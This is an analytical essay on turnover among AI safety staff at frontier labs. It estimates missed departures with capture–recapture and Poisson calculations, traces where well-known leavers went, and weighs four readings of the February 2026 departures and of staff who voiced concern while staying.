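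A lab could end most of this guesswork by publishing its own turnover rate. In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Its key findings cover hiring, output per employee and the use of AI agents, but they don't include a turnover rate.

Stock offerings are another possible source, since companies have to disclose a lot to investors before selling them shares. Under US rules, companies must report the number of employees and any staffing measures that management relies on, where these are material, but the rules do not specifically require a turnover rate. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with regulators on 26 October. The filing put headcount at about 5,300 on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee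 Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That number could be part of the denominator for a companywide turnover rate, but calculating the rate would also require the number of departures. Even a companywide rate would reveal little about safety staff, because sales, engineering and office staff would dominate it.

The other labs' public offerings have the same limitation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026 and that people expect OpenAI's offering next year. A turnover rate for all of SpaceX would mostly reflect departures among people who build rockets and satellites.

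Around the time of Anthropic's offering, the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the company's median employee had been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). That estimate is compatible with almost no departures, so it isn't evidence of high turnover. A company that doubles in size every nine months will have a median tenure of nine months even if nobody leaves, because half its staff will have arrived in the last nine months. Zeki's figure for the growth of Anthropic's technical staff, 152% a year, means doubling about every nine months.

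### How missing exits distort comparisons

The compiler was more likely to hear about safety departures than others, so most of the people missing from the count probably did not work on safety. This makes the comparison between safety staff and everyone else less reliable than if the count had missed both groups equally often.

Of the 56 people whose departures were traced, 19 (34%) worked in safety. If 118 people left in total and none of the 62 untraced people worked in safety, the safety share would be 16%. If the total was 65, the share would be 29% under the same assumption.

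If the total was 118, the 62 untraced exits can't have had the same mix as the traced ones. With the same mix, about 21 of them would be safety staff, bringing the group's losses to 40, which is at least as many people as it had. So most of the untraced leavers must have come from outside AGI safety, although some may have done practical alignment work and would count as safety staff under a broader definition.

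The gap in departure rates also shrinks. This table uses two estimates of the safety group's losses, the cautious one (27.5%) and Kokotajlo's (47%), again on the assumption that every untraced exit was outside the group.

| Total exits assumed | Rate for everyone else | Safety rate, cautious estimate | Safety rate, Kokotajlo's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 5% | 5.5 times as high | 9 times as high |
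| 65 | 6% | 4.4 times as high | 7.5 times as high |
| 118 | 13.5% | 2 times as high | 3.5 times as high |

AGI safety staff still left faster than their colleagues in every row. But a reader who counts only the traced exits could conclude that they left nine times as fast when they actually left twice as fast. The comparison is therefore good evidence that OpenAI had a particular problem keeping these people in 2024, but much weaker evidence of how large the problem was.

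### Estimating a total from two lists

Another method, called capture–recapture, estimates the missing exits without assuming a turnover rate. Ecologists developed it to count animals, such as the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch more later. If half of the later catch has marks, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake.

For staff departures, two people would each make a list of leavers, and the names on both lists would play the part of the marked fish. If one list has *a* names, the other has *b* and they share *m*, the estimated total is:

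(a + 1)(b + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

For example, suppose two invented lists of 40 and 30 names share 20. The longer list includes 20 of the 30 names on the shorter one, so it seems to include about two-thirds of all leavers, which would make the total about 60. The formula gives nearly the same answer, 41 × 31 ÷ 21 − 1, or about 60. (Adding and subtracting 1 makes the estimate more accurate for short lists and keeps it from failing when the lists share no names.) Together the lists contain 50 different people, so about ten leavers are on neither. The uncertainty is large for lists this short, and a 95% range would run from about 50 to 70.

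The method assumes that both lists cover the same group of employees over the same period, and that the compilers can tell when two entries refer to the same person. It also assumes that being on one list doesn't make someone more likely to be on the other. For AI labs this last assumption is usually false, because the compilers tend to read the same news.

Suppose 100 people leave, and 30 of them are in the news. Two compilers both include all 30. Each also finds ten of the other 70 on LinkedIn, and by chance one person is among both tens. Both lists then have 40 names, and they share 31. The formula gives 41 × 41 ÷ 32 − 1, or about 52, which is only a little over half the true number. The overlap is large because both compilers saw the same headlines, and it makes the lists look nearly complete. Someone who has no LinkedIn profile and never appears in the news will be missing from both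 lists, however carefully the compilers work.

Copying names from one list to another is a worse problem. All 11 of Goldman's names are among the staff-letter count's 19 safety leavers, so the formula gives a total of exactly 19, as if nobody were missing. But the compiler had taken seven of the 11 from Goldman's article.

To correct for the copying, we can count only the names the compiler found in other ways. The compiler found seven of the 14 people who probably made up Kokotajlo's estimate this way, and four of those seven were also in Goldman's article. The formula then gives 8 × 12 ÷ 5 − 1, or about 18 departures, four more than the 14 known ones. But with only four shared names, any total from 14 to about 25 is plausible. The shared names were the famous ones (Kokotajlo, Sutskever, Leike and Schulman), which makes the estimate too low. Goldman may also have left out some earlier departures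 because the article concentrated on recent months, which would make the estimate too high.

A better test would use the two counts of people who left among the 702 signers of the staff letter. Live Data counted 41 and the staff-letter count lists 37, but neither source gives the number of names that appear on both lists, and the estimate would depend heavily on that number.

| Names on both lists | Estimated signers who left | Equivalent loss per year |
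|---|---|---|
| 35 | 43 | 7% |
| 26 | 58 | 10% |
| 20 | 75 | 13% |
| 14 | 105 | 18% |

An overlap of about 26 names would support the view that few exits are missing, while an overlap of 14 would support a rate close to SignalFire's. Live Data relied heavily on LinkedIn, and the spreadsheet behind the staff-letter count seems to have as well, so the lists probably share more names than two independent searches would. A small overlap would therefore be strong evidence that many people had left unnoticed, but a large one could mean either that both lists were nearly complete or that both had missed the same people with out-of-date profiles.

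## Replacement hiring and moves between labs

Even a complete list of people who left would not show how much safety work had stopped. Some leavers do almost the same work for a rival a few weeks later, while others never work on AI safety again. When someone leaves, the team loses a colleague who knew its projects, and the company loses an employee, which is what a turnover rate measures. The AI safety field as a whole, which spans labs, nonprofits, universities and governments, loses someone only if that person stops doing safety work.

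### Where well-known leavers went

Jan Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI in May 2024. In *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, Lazzaro (2024) thought Leike's new job sounded almost identical to his old one. Leike posted that he was going to "continue the superalignment mission" with a new team, whose research would include how people can supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check.

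Andrea Vallone made the same move after leaving OpenAI in late 2025. She had founded its Model Policy team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. In her last year there, she led research on how chatbots should respond to users who become emotionally dependent on them or show signs of mental illness. Several families had by then filed lawsuits over users who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. OpenAI lost the leader of that research when it needed one, but she kept working on AI risks at Anthropic.

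John Schulman left OpenAI in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment research at Anthropic, and said that OpenAI's leaders had supported such research. *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he left Anthropic five months later for a startup Murati was setting up. The startup had no clear product direction yet, and neither his role nor his reason for leaving Anthropic was public. He stayed in safety work when he left OpenAI, but may have left it when he joined the startup.

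Others continued working on AI outside the labs. Daniel Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts of AI development. Miles Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes a think tank that wants outside auditors to verify what AI developers claim about safety and security. Fortune (2026) describes its purpose as stopping AI companies from evaluating themselves.

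| Move | Loss to the safety team | Loss to the company (turnover) | Loss to safety work as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, from OpenAI to Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vallone, from OpenAI to Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Brundage, from OpenAI to AVERI | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Schulman, from Anthropic to Murati's startup | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Candela, from Preparedness to healthcare work at OpenAI | 1 | 0 | Up to 1 |

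Candela's job change had the opposite effect to Leike's. It probably took most of one person's working time away from safety work without adding to turnover.

Turnover can be much higher than the loss to the field. Suppose two labs have an average of 50 safety staff each. In one year, eight people leave Lab A, six of them for Lab B, and four leave Lab B, three of them for Lab A. Turnover is 16% at Lab A, 8% at Lab B, and 12% overall. But only three of the 100 people have stopped doing safety work, so the field has lost 3%.

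A zero in the last column of the table is accurate only if people are as useful in their new jobs as in their old ones, which is doubtful in some cases. Now that he is at Anthropic, Leike can make OpenAI's models safer only if he publishes methods that OpenAI adopts, and he can't take OpenAI's confidential information with him. Brundage gained the freedom to publish but gave up his place in OpenAI's internal discussions. These exits matter to someone whose main worry is that OpenAI will release a dangerous model, even though nobody left the field.

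People also disagree about the value of safety work at Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the company's safety culture as relatively strong but inadequate. In his view, Anthropic looks very good to people who think its approaches can solve the problem, but things look grim to those who think its approaches fall well short. A pessimist could see each researcher who moves there as helping the company build a dangerous technology.

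### Leavers who stop safety work

Well-known departures may overstate how many people keep working on AI safety after leaving a lab, because they involve senior people who have many offers and whose moves reporters follow. *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026) calls Johannes Heidecke the sixth senior safety leader to leave OpenAI in two years and gives destinations for four of the earlier leavers. Leike and Vallone went to Anthropic, and Brundage and Steven Adler went to nonprofits working on AI safety.

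Exhaustion is a plausible reason for stopping, but it is hard to interpret, as Lilian Weng's case shows. Weng, formerly OpenAI's safety lead, left in November 2024 and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Murati. In July 2026 she stepped down, writing that she had been ill more often in the past seven months than at any other time in her life, and that stress and workload had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically". OpenAI confirmed the next day that she was returning, according to *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026). Her new job is on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI.

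Weng had found being a co-founder bad for her health and wanted a more focused job, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. She left the company out of exhaustion but stayed in the industry. Her exhaustion came from running a startup, so it is weak evidence about the strain of safety work. Her return to OpenAI does show that one of the three kinds of loss can later be reversed while another remains. OpenAI regained an employee, but its safety staff did not regain a member unless her new job turns out to be mainly about the risks of self-improving AI.

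Constantin notes that other AI leaders had also stepped back for their health that year. Leaders' absences tend to become public because they need explaining, but a junior researcher who burns out can leave without a public explanation. Outsiders usually use next jobs to trace people who left quietly, so they may miss someone who is recovering at home or retraining as a teacher.

Leavers who take other safety jobs are easier to trace, so the traced leavers are a misleading sample. Suppose 20 safety staff leave a lab, 12 for other safety jobs and eight to do something else. A researcher carefully compiling a list of leavers finds 11 of the 12 but only two of the eight. Two of the 13 people on the list (15%) have stopped safety work, although the true share is 40%.

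A list of departures could also make the opposite mistake and record researchers as having left the field when they may only be waiting to start their next job. Google DeepMind reportedly holds some AI researchers to noncompete clauses of six to 12 months, during which they draw their normal salaries without working, according to Nolan's 2025 article. The field does still lose up to a year of their work.

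### Arrivals

New hires get much less attention than resignations, and coverage of them is often about something else. When Anthropic hired Holden Karnofsky, who is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, to work on its responsible scaling policy and other safety planning for highly advanced AI, Fortune (2025) drew attention to the number of close family members with influential roles there. Joe Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic on a personal blog. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East covered OpenAI's recruitment of Scandinaro, an Anthropic safety veteran, but its headline also mentioned departures (*OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*).

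A new hire at a lab, like a departure, can leave the size of the field unchanged. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says he had spent almost seven years at a grantmaker, where he came to lead a team that studied the potential impact of very powerful AI. He was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. His move added to Anthropic's staff but not to the field, because he already worked in it. The field grows only when newcomers join, such as recent graduates or engineers from other specialties.

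The most recent figures on hiring are Zeki Data's ratios of hires to departures, which range from about 2 to 1 at Google DeepMind to 22 to 1 at Anthropic. Zeki also found that 25% of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Nolan's 2026 article. So at least 60% went to another large AI developer. The other 40% could include founders of startups, academics and people with no new job.

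Zeki doesn't separate safety staff from other researchers and engineers, but it could, since it already compares leavers and joiners by specialty. It found that 19.2% of DeepMind's leavers specialized in large language models and multimodal systems, against 15.6% of its joiners. DeepMind probably still gained these specialists overall, though Nolan describes the difference as a net loss. If it hired 200 people for every 100 who left, it lost about 19 of them and hired about 31. A similar comparison for safety researchers, with numbers as well as shares, would show whether a lab was replacing the ones it lost.

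SignalFire's data on moves between labs may partly reflect the labs' sizes. In its 2025 report, SignalFire estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and put the ratio for DeepMind at nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. It is unclear whether these ratios compare numbers of people or each engineer's chance of moving. If one lab has 2,000 engineers, its rival has 500, and 2% of each group move to the other lab, 40 people go one way and ten the other. The ratio is then 4 to 1 even if the two labs are equally attractive. SignalFire thought some of the flow from DeepMind was to be expected, since DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff and Anthropic was the fashionable startup.

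Publicized moves between OpenAI and Anthropic are better evidence of which way safety staff mostly go than of how large the imbalance is. Leike, Schulman and Vallone all went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Scandinaro went from Anthropic to OpenAI, but four moves by well-known people aren't enough to establish a ratio for safety staff.

SignalFire's and Zeki's hiring ratios also differ widely. OODA Loop reports SignalFire's 2025 finding that Anthropic was hiring engineers 2.68 times as fast as it was losing them, compared with 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) describes the same data as covering one year. Zeki's ratio for Anthropic is eight times as high as SignalFire's.

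Different job categories and periods may explain some of this, but 2.68 is difficult to square with other evidence about Anthropic. Suppose its engineers grew in number by 152% a year, Zeki's estimate for technical staff:

1. A group of 100 engineers would grow to 252, a net gain of 152.
2. At 2.68 hires per departure, each departure comes with a net gain of 1.68 people, so about 90 people must have left.
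3. Average headcount was 176, so turnover was about 51%.

SignalFire's retention figure for Anthropic implies a loss of about 11% a year. Either the engineers it tracked grew in number far more slowly than Zeki's group, or at least one of these figures doesn't measure what it seems to. SignalFire's latest report (2026) has no new figures on moves between labs, so it doesn't resolve the question.

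### Safety headcount and safety hiring

The number of safety staff each lab hires in a year would be the most useful figure, but outsiders have only partial data. One piece is Olson's March 2026 estimate, which implies that Google DeepMind and Anthropic together have about 170 safety staff, compared with about 200 at OpenAI.

OpenAI's share is very loosely comparable to Leike's figures from July 2023, which total at least 120 or so people across Superalignment and practical alignment. If Olson's 200 covers the same kinds of work, OpenAI has replaced every safety researcher who left in between and added up to about 80 more. The definitions probably differ, since Olson's is unknown and Leike was speaking off the cuff. But the comparison makes it unlikely that the 2024 departures left OpenAI with hardly any safety staff.

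A company's safety staff can grow in number and still become a smaller share of its workforce. Mentat points out that, days after Olson's column, OpenAI was reported to be planning to nearly double its total headcount during 2026. To keep the same proportion of safety staff, it would have to hire almost 200 more of them that year and also replace everyone who left.

Job advertisements give little sign of where replacements would come from. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up only 7% of OpenAI's open roles in March 2026 and 12% of Anthropic's, while sales and related jobs made up 28% and 31%. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its listings, so it had about 700 openings, including roughly 50 in research. The analysis has no category for safety, some safety jobs are in engineering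 or policy, and the number of hires may differ from the number of openings.

In its 2026 report, SignalFire found that 9.2% of staff at six AI labs worked in human resources and recruiting. Olson estimated that 3.4% of staff at four labs worked on safety. Even allowing for the different labs and methods, the companies seem to employ at least twice as many people in human resources and recruiting as in safety.

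### Experience and standing

Critics of the labs can reply that headcount is the wrong measure. A team can replace everyone who leaves and still lose its most experienced members, including the few who could persuade an executive to delay a launch.

A team of 50 might have ten veterans with five years' experience each and 40 people with one year each, for a total of 90 years. If five veterans leave and the lab hires five graduates with no experience, headcount is unchanged and turnover is only 10%, but total experience falls by 28%, to 65 years. Hiring five people with three years' experience each from a rival instead would bring the total to 80 years, but they would still have to learn how this lab's models and decisions work, and the rival would have lost them.

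Labs' spending suggests that they find experienced people hard to replace. OpenAI reportedly offered some top researchers retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and additional equity worth $20 million or more, to stop them from joining Ilya Sutskever's startup (Nolan, 2025). It is unclear from the article whether safety staff received such offers. According to Axios, research depends on trust and long-lasting teams, so frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain.

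Influence is harder to measure than headcount, and safety staff can lose it without any change in their number. Fortune reported that before Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, she often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial side of the company. If she sometimes sided with the researchers, her exit may have reduced safety staff's influence more than the loss of several colleagues would have, although it doesn't count toward their turnover. How often she did so is not public.

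New hires may also be less willing to object. A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried about people joining for the money and not the mission. Employees waiting for valuable shares to vest have a reason to avoid a fight over a launch date. Amodei's reported concern was about new staff in general, and safety researchers may be less likely than others to join for the money.

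Experienced people don't seem to guarantee a safety team influence. An OpenAI co-founder co-led Superalignment, but the team never got the computing power the company had promised it. A newcomer can also have a strong position from the start, as Karnofsky may have had at Anthropic, where he reported directly to the chief science officer.

Influence can also come from a company's rules rather than individuals. When OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese in 2026, its research chief, Mark Chen, said the change would involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches, according to 苗. If that happens, a less experienced team could have more say than Leike's did. But Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, so she may now settle a dispute between the two before anyone else hears about it. The best test would be a record of how often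 safety staff asked for a delay and how often they got one, before and after the senior people left.

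## When more public departures mean higher turnover

Labs don't publish records of that kind, so outsiders tend to argue from the headlines: more safety researchers are leaving in public, so turnover must have gone up. The argument needs three premises:

1. The number of public departures has risen.
2. The publicity rate has not changed.
3. Safety headcount has not grown enough to explain the rise.

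The second and third premises are necessary because turnover is only one of three factors behind the number of public departures:

Public exits = headcount × turnover rate × publicity rate

A hypothetical lab with 200 safety staff, 15% annual turnover and a publicity rate of 10% has 200 × 0.15 × 0.10 = 3 public exits a year. If a few years later it has 400 safety staff and 20% of departures become public, but turnover is still 15%, it has 400 × 0.15 × 0.20 = 12 public exits a year. An outsider who assumed that headcount and the publicity rate had stayed the same would conclude that turnover had quadrupled to 60%. An outsider who knew about the hiring but not the extra publicity would estimate 30%.

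Because the publicity rate can't exceed 100%, the formula implies that turnover must be at least public exits divided by headcount. For the invented lab with 400 safety staff, that minimum is 3%, which rules out very little. For OpenAI's AGI safety staff in 2024, even the cautious count of 11 named leavers from a group of 40 gives a minimum of 27.5%, whatever we assume about press coverage. Public departures are most informative when a team is small and a large share of its members have left publicly.

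### Checking the premises

Public departures may not have risen steadily. Of the sixteen people with the best-known exits between 2023 and October 2026, one left in 2023, six in 2024, one in 2025 and eight in 2026. The 2026 count is eight times the 2025 count but only a third higher than the 2024 count. These figures also omit many less famous people who left OpenAI in 2024.

Small counts also vary by chance. Suppose nine public exits occur over two years in which the underlying rate stays the same. The second year will contain six or more of them about a quarter of the time, so a rise from three to six is weak evidence of a real change. A rise from three to twelve is much stronger evidence, because chance alone would put twelve or more of the fifteen exits in the second year only about 2% of the time.

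Safety teams have probably grown. OpenAI seems to have had at least 120 safety staff in 2023 and around 200 in 2026, if the two estimates cover the same kinds of work. That growth alone could have increased its public departures by up to two-thirds.

The publicity rate is the hardest of the three to check, and audience figures don't measure it well. Jacob Coxon's resignation post reached a far larger audience than Jan Leike's, but each counts as one public departure. A bigger audience might raise the publicity rate indirectly, if editors assign more reporters to departures or if departing staff see more reason to make a statement. Manthorpe (2026), in *Do the latest AI resignations actually mean the world is in 'peril'?*, observes that people now often treat even a quiet move between AI companies as some kind of signal.

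### How often chance produces a cluster

Several departures in one month look like a pattern, but independent events bunch together more often than most people expect. Suppose public exits from safety teams average six a year, and each is as likely to happen at one time as another. The chance that some calendar month will have three or more is easy to work out with the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events:

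1. Six exits a year is an average of 0.5 a month.
2. The chance that a given month has none, one or two is e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2), or about 98.6%.
3. The chance that all 12 months have two or fewer is 0.986^12, or about 84%.
4. So in about 16% of years, at least one month will have three or more.

Six exits a year is a long-run average, so some years will have more. If every year had exactly six, the chance would be about 11%. But journalists also notice exits that fall close together in different calendar months. If any 30-day stretch counts, the chance is roughly 30% at an average of six exits a year.

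Real departures aren't independent, so clusters are even more common. Suppose the six exits are three pairs of colleagues who leave together. The chance that at least one calendar month has three or more exits then rises from 16% to about 28%, although turnover is the same. Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI together in 2024, and the company fired three safety researchers together in 2026. A reorganization, product launch or share-vesting date can also prompt several people to leave at once.

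If one departure prompts another, the effect on turnover depends on what the second person would otherwise have done. Someone who leaves in March because a friend did adds to the year's total if they would otherwise have stayed for years, but not if they would have left in October anyway. A cluster of departures followed by an unusually quiet few months would suggest that most of those people had left earlier than they had planned.

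### The exits of February 2026

In the second week of February 2026, departures from three AI companies made the news within about three days, and five people received most of the coverage. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) quoted the technology investor Jason Calacanis as saying he had never seen so many technologists voice concerns so strongly or so often.

| Person | Lab and role | Type of exit | Stated reason | When |
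|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, head of the Safeguards Research team | Resignation | The difficulty of acting on one's values; a wish to study poetry | 9 February |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, research scientist | Resignation | Advertising in ChatGPT | Announced 11 February |
| Ryan Beiermeister | OpenAI, safety executive | Dismissal | Alleged discrimination, which she denies | Early January |
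| Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba | xAI, co-founders | Unclear | None given | 9 and 10 February |

Sharma is the clearest case of a safety employee resigning. Several outlets reported that he announced his resignation on Tuesday, but the post reproduced in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) is dated Monday. In his letter, he warned that "the world is in peril" and referred to a series of connected crises, not only AI. According to CNN, he mentioned Anthropic only vaguely in the letter and did not explain why he was leaving.

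Some headlines also overstated Sharma's seniority, though his departure added one person to turnover whatever his title. NDTV's headline was *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*. Anthropic told CNN that he was not its head of safety and did not run its broader safeguards. The company had an interest in making the loss sound smaller, but its correction is consistent with the description of Sharma as the head of one research team.

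Hitzig had been at OpenAI for two years. In a New York Times essay, she argued that people had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and that advertising built on those conversations could manipulate them. Her concern was harm to users, but her job title doesn't show whether she worked mainly on safety. She could have been a member of the safety staff or someone from another department who left over a safety issue.

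OpenAI fired Beiermeister in early January, Tech Brew noted, but the Wall Street Journal reported it on 10 February. She had opposed a planned ChatGPT mode for adult content and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI said it fired her because she had discriminated against a male employee, and that the firing had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false". Whoever is right, her exit counts toward safety turnover for January.

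Wu and Ba, who were not safety staff, posted friendly farewells, while Elon Musk wrote that a reorganization of xAI had "required parting ways with some people". Their exits left the company with half of its founders, and at least five other employees announced their departures the same week. CNN thought so many departures in so short a time stood out, even for an industry where senior people often change jobs. xAI was about to merge with SpaceX, which could explain many of the departures. By Olson's estimate, xAI also had only two or three safety staff, so even a mass departure from the company would barely change the total for safety teams.

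Sorting the exits this way leaves one safety departure in February, or two if Hitzig is counted. If public exits are independent and average six a year, about 27% of years will have a calendar week with two or more. It is therefore not very surprising that Sharma and Hitzig resigned in the same week.

### Four readings of the same departures

Whizy Kim, who wrote Tech Brew's article, accepts that turnover at big technology companies isn't abnormal, but she thinks that so many high-profile exits in such a short time point to "a bigger ethical problem". The column *Why are AI leaders fleeing?* (2026) goes further and argues that people who care about building AI safely are leaving and that people who care about making money from it quickly are replacing them. Its examples include executives from Apple and from VERSES AI, a smaller company whose board wanted a more commercial strategy. Those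 exits may show a change in the industry's mood, but they can't show that safety teams are losing staff unusually fast.

In May 2024, Mowshowitz made a better case for an abnormal loss because he compared departures with the size of a team. He listed seven safety researchers who had left OpenAI in six months and compared them with a Superalignment team of about 20, while acknowledging that he had no full list of people who might have left. Seven out of 20 would be 35% in half a year. That is too high for the team itself, since one of the seven, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on governance, but later counts of a wider group also found heavy losses.

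His second measure is much weaker. He asked three chatbots to name the ten people, past or present, who had mattered most to AGI safety at OpenAI. On average, more than 70% of the people on each list had left, which he thought was far too many to be a coincidence. But the lists covered the company's whole history and included people who had left years earlier, such as Dario Amodei. SignalFire estimated that OpenAI as a whole lost 18.1% of its staff a year. At that rate, about 70% of any group would be gone after six years, and OpenAI was more than eight years old.

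Manthorpe comes closest to treating the February exits as ordinary turnover. He writes that, on closer inspection, they "have little in common": one person had vague worries about values, another objected to advertisements, and the xAI staff gave few reasons. A rough calculation supports this view. If OpenAI has 200 safety staff who leave at 18.1% a year and Anthropic has 85 who leave at 10.6% (the companywide rates implied by SignalFire's data), the two labs would lose about 45 safety staff a year, or nearly four a month. One or two public departures in February would be unremarkable. However, one or two would also be unremarkable if safety turnover were twice as high and fewer leavers spoke out, which weakens the argument.

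Sigal Samuel, a Vox journalist whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, wrote in 2024 that OpenAI was "positively hemorrhaging" employees who cared about safety, and that few of them would say why in public, partly because of its exit agreements. Her sources described trust in Sam Altman collapsing bit by bit. If most unhappy employees leave quietly, there are several such departures for each public resignation.

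The agreements gave her good reason to think that many complaints were hidden. The departures themselves were less hidden, since 16 of the 19 traced departures from AGI safety and related work became public. A low but steady publicity rate also can't explain a rise in public departures. If one departure in ten becomes public every year, the public count is a tenth of the total, but its trend is still accurate. The trend becomes misleading when the publicity rate changes. OpenAI's release of former staff from their agreements in 2024 may have raised the rate. If it did, later public departures would exaggerate any increase in turnover.

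Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Manthorpe that the wave was partly an illusion. As AI has become more important, walkouts have become more newsworthy, "so we observe more clusters". At the invented lab, for example, with three public exits a year, about 3% of years would include a calendar month with three or more public exits. With twelve a year, about 63% of years would, even though turnover stayed at 15%.

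Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, also attributes the attention Coxon's resignation received to a change in the public mood. That can explain why one exit became so widely known, but it doesn't show how many other exits reporters would have missed a few years earlier. Shevlin thought press attention was only part of the explanation. He said that arguments inside companies about how to use AI might also be making more employees leave.

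A complete list of a lab's safety staff over several years would separate the four readings.

| Reading | Held by | What the list would show |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal loss | Kim | Safety staff leaving faster than colleagues with similar jobs and tenure |
| Ordinary churn | Manthorpe | Safety staff and their colleagues leaving at similar rates |
| Visible part of a larger loss | Samuel | Many quiet exits for each public one, often for the same reasons |
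| Product of press attention | Shevlin | Steady turnover, with a growing share of exits in the news |

The staff letter from OpenAI is the closest thing to such a list, and it supports the view that the company lost AGI safety staff unusually fast in 2024. They left at least twice as fast as their colleagues, even after a generous allowance for missed exits. Nothing comparable exists for February 2026. Ordinary turnover and heavy press coverage are enough to explain that month's departures, so the departures give little reason to think that turnover had risen.

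### Staff who object and stay

Headlines can exaggerate turnover, but a shortage of departures can also be falsely reassuring. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when they think an organization is getting worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyal members tend to try voice for longer, and their complaints have more influence if they could easily leave.

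Turnover counts only the people who leave, so it can stay the same even as more staff become worried. Suppose 40 of a lab's 200 safety staff think the lab is acting recklessly, and 10% of those 40 quit over it each year, which makes four departures. Now suppose the worried group doubles to 80, but managers start to listen, and only 5% of the group quit each year. The lab still has four departures a year.

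In September 2026, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, three members of its safety staff voiced concern publicly but did not resign with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was correct. Nolan reports that Hubinger also put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg. These statements are better evidence of concern among Anthropic's safety staff than Coxon's exit is, since Coxon didn't work on safety.

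Hieu Pham had done something similar at OpenAI in February. He wrote that he could finally feel the existential threat from AI, and Axios described him as an employee, not as someone who had quit. The same article covered the departures, so readers could easily misremember him as one of the people who left.

A much larger group signed the July 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It passed 1,200 signatures within about a day and later passed 1,300. Lichtenberg counts the petition and Coxon's resignation among at least five notable "safety-motivated" exits or mass statements since 2023. The petition added nothing to turnover because its signers still worked at the labs, though grouping it with resignations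 may be a fair way to count warnings.

Some people may have signed without meaning to protest against their employer. The signers included senior executives, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Many signers may have agreed with their bosses that no lab could safely slow down alone. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous in the copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on 28 July (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Nearly a quarter did not want their names on a statement that their chief scientist or chief executive might have supported. Some may just have valued their privacy, but others probably thought it risky to speak about AI's dangers under their own names.

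Employees who stay can sometimes change what a company does. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Staff also say they helped persuade the company to work with states on regulation, and it backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Top researchers are influential partly because they are scarce. One OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must make safety a priority and accept regulation to keep the best researchers. The possibility that researchers will leave therefore seems to give their objections more weight, as Hirschman would have expected.

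It is hard to say how much the researchers achieved. Curi's sources also think that executives were responding to a public backlash and expected some regulation anyway. OpenAI said its positions depended mainly on how fast its own technology was advancing. A scientist whom every lab wants to hire has far more leverage than someone who writes safety reports.

By November, staff had become more worried. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI pointed to new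 safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

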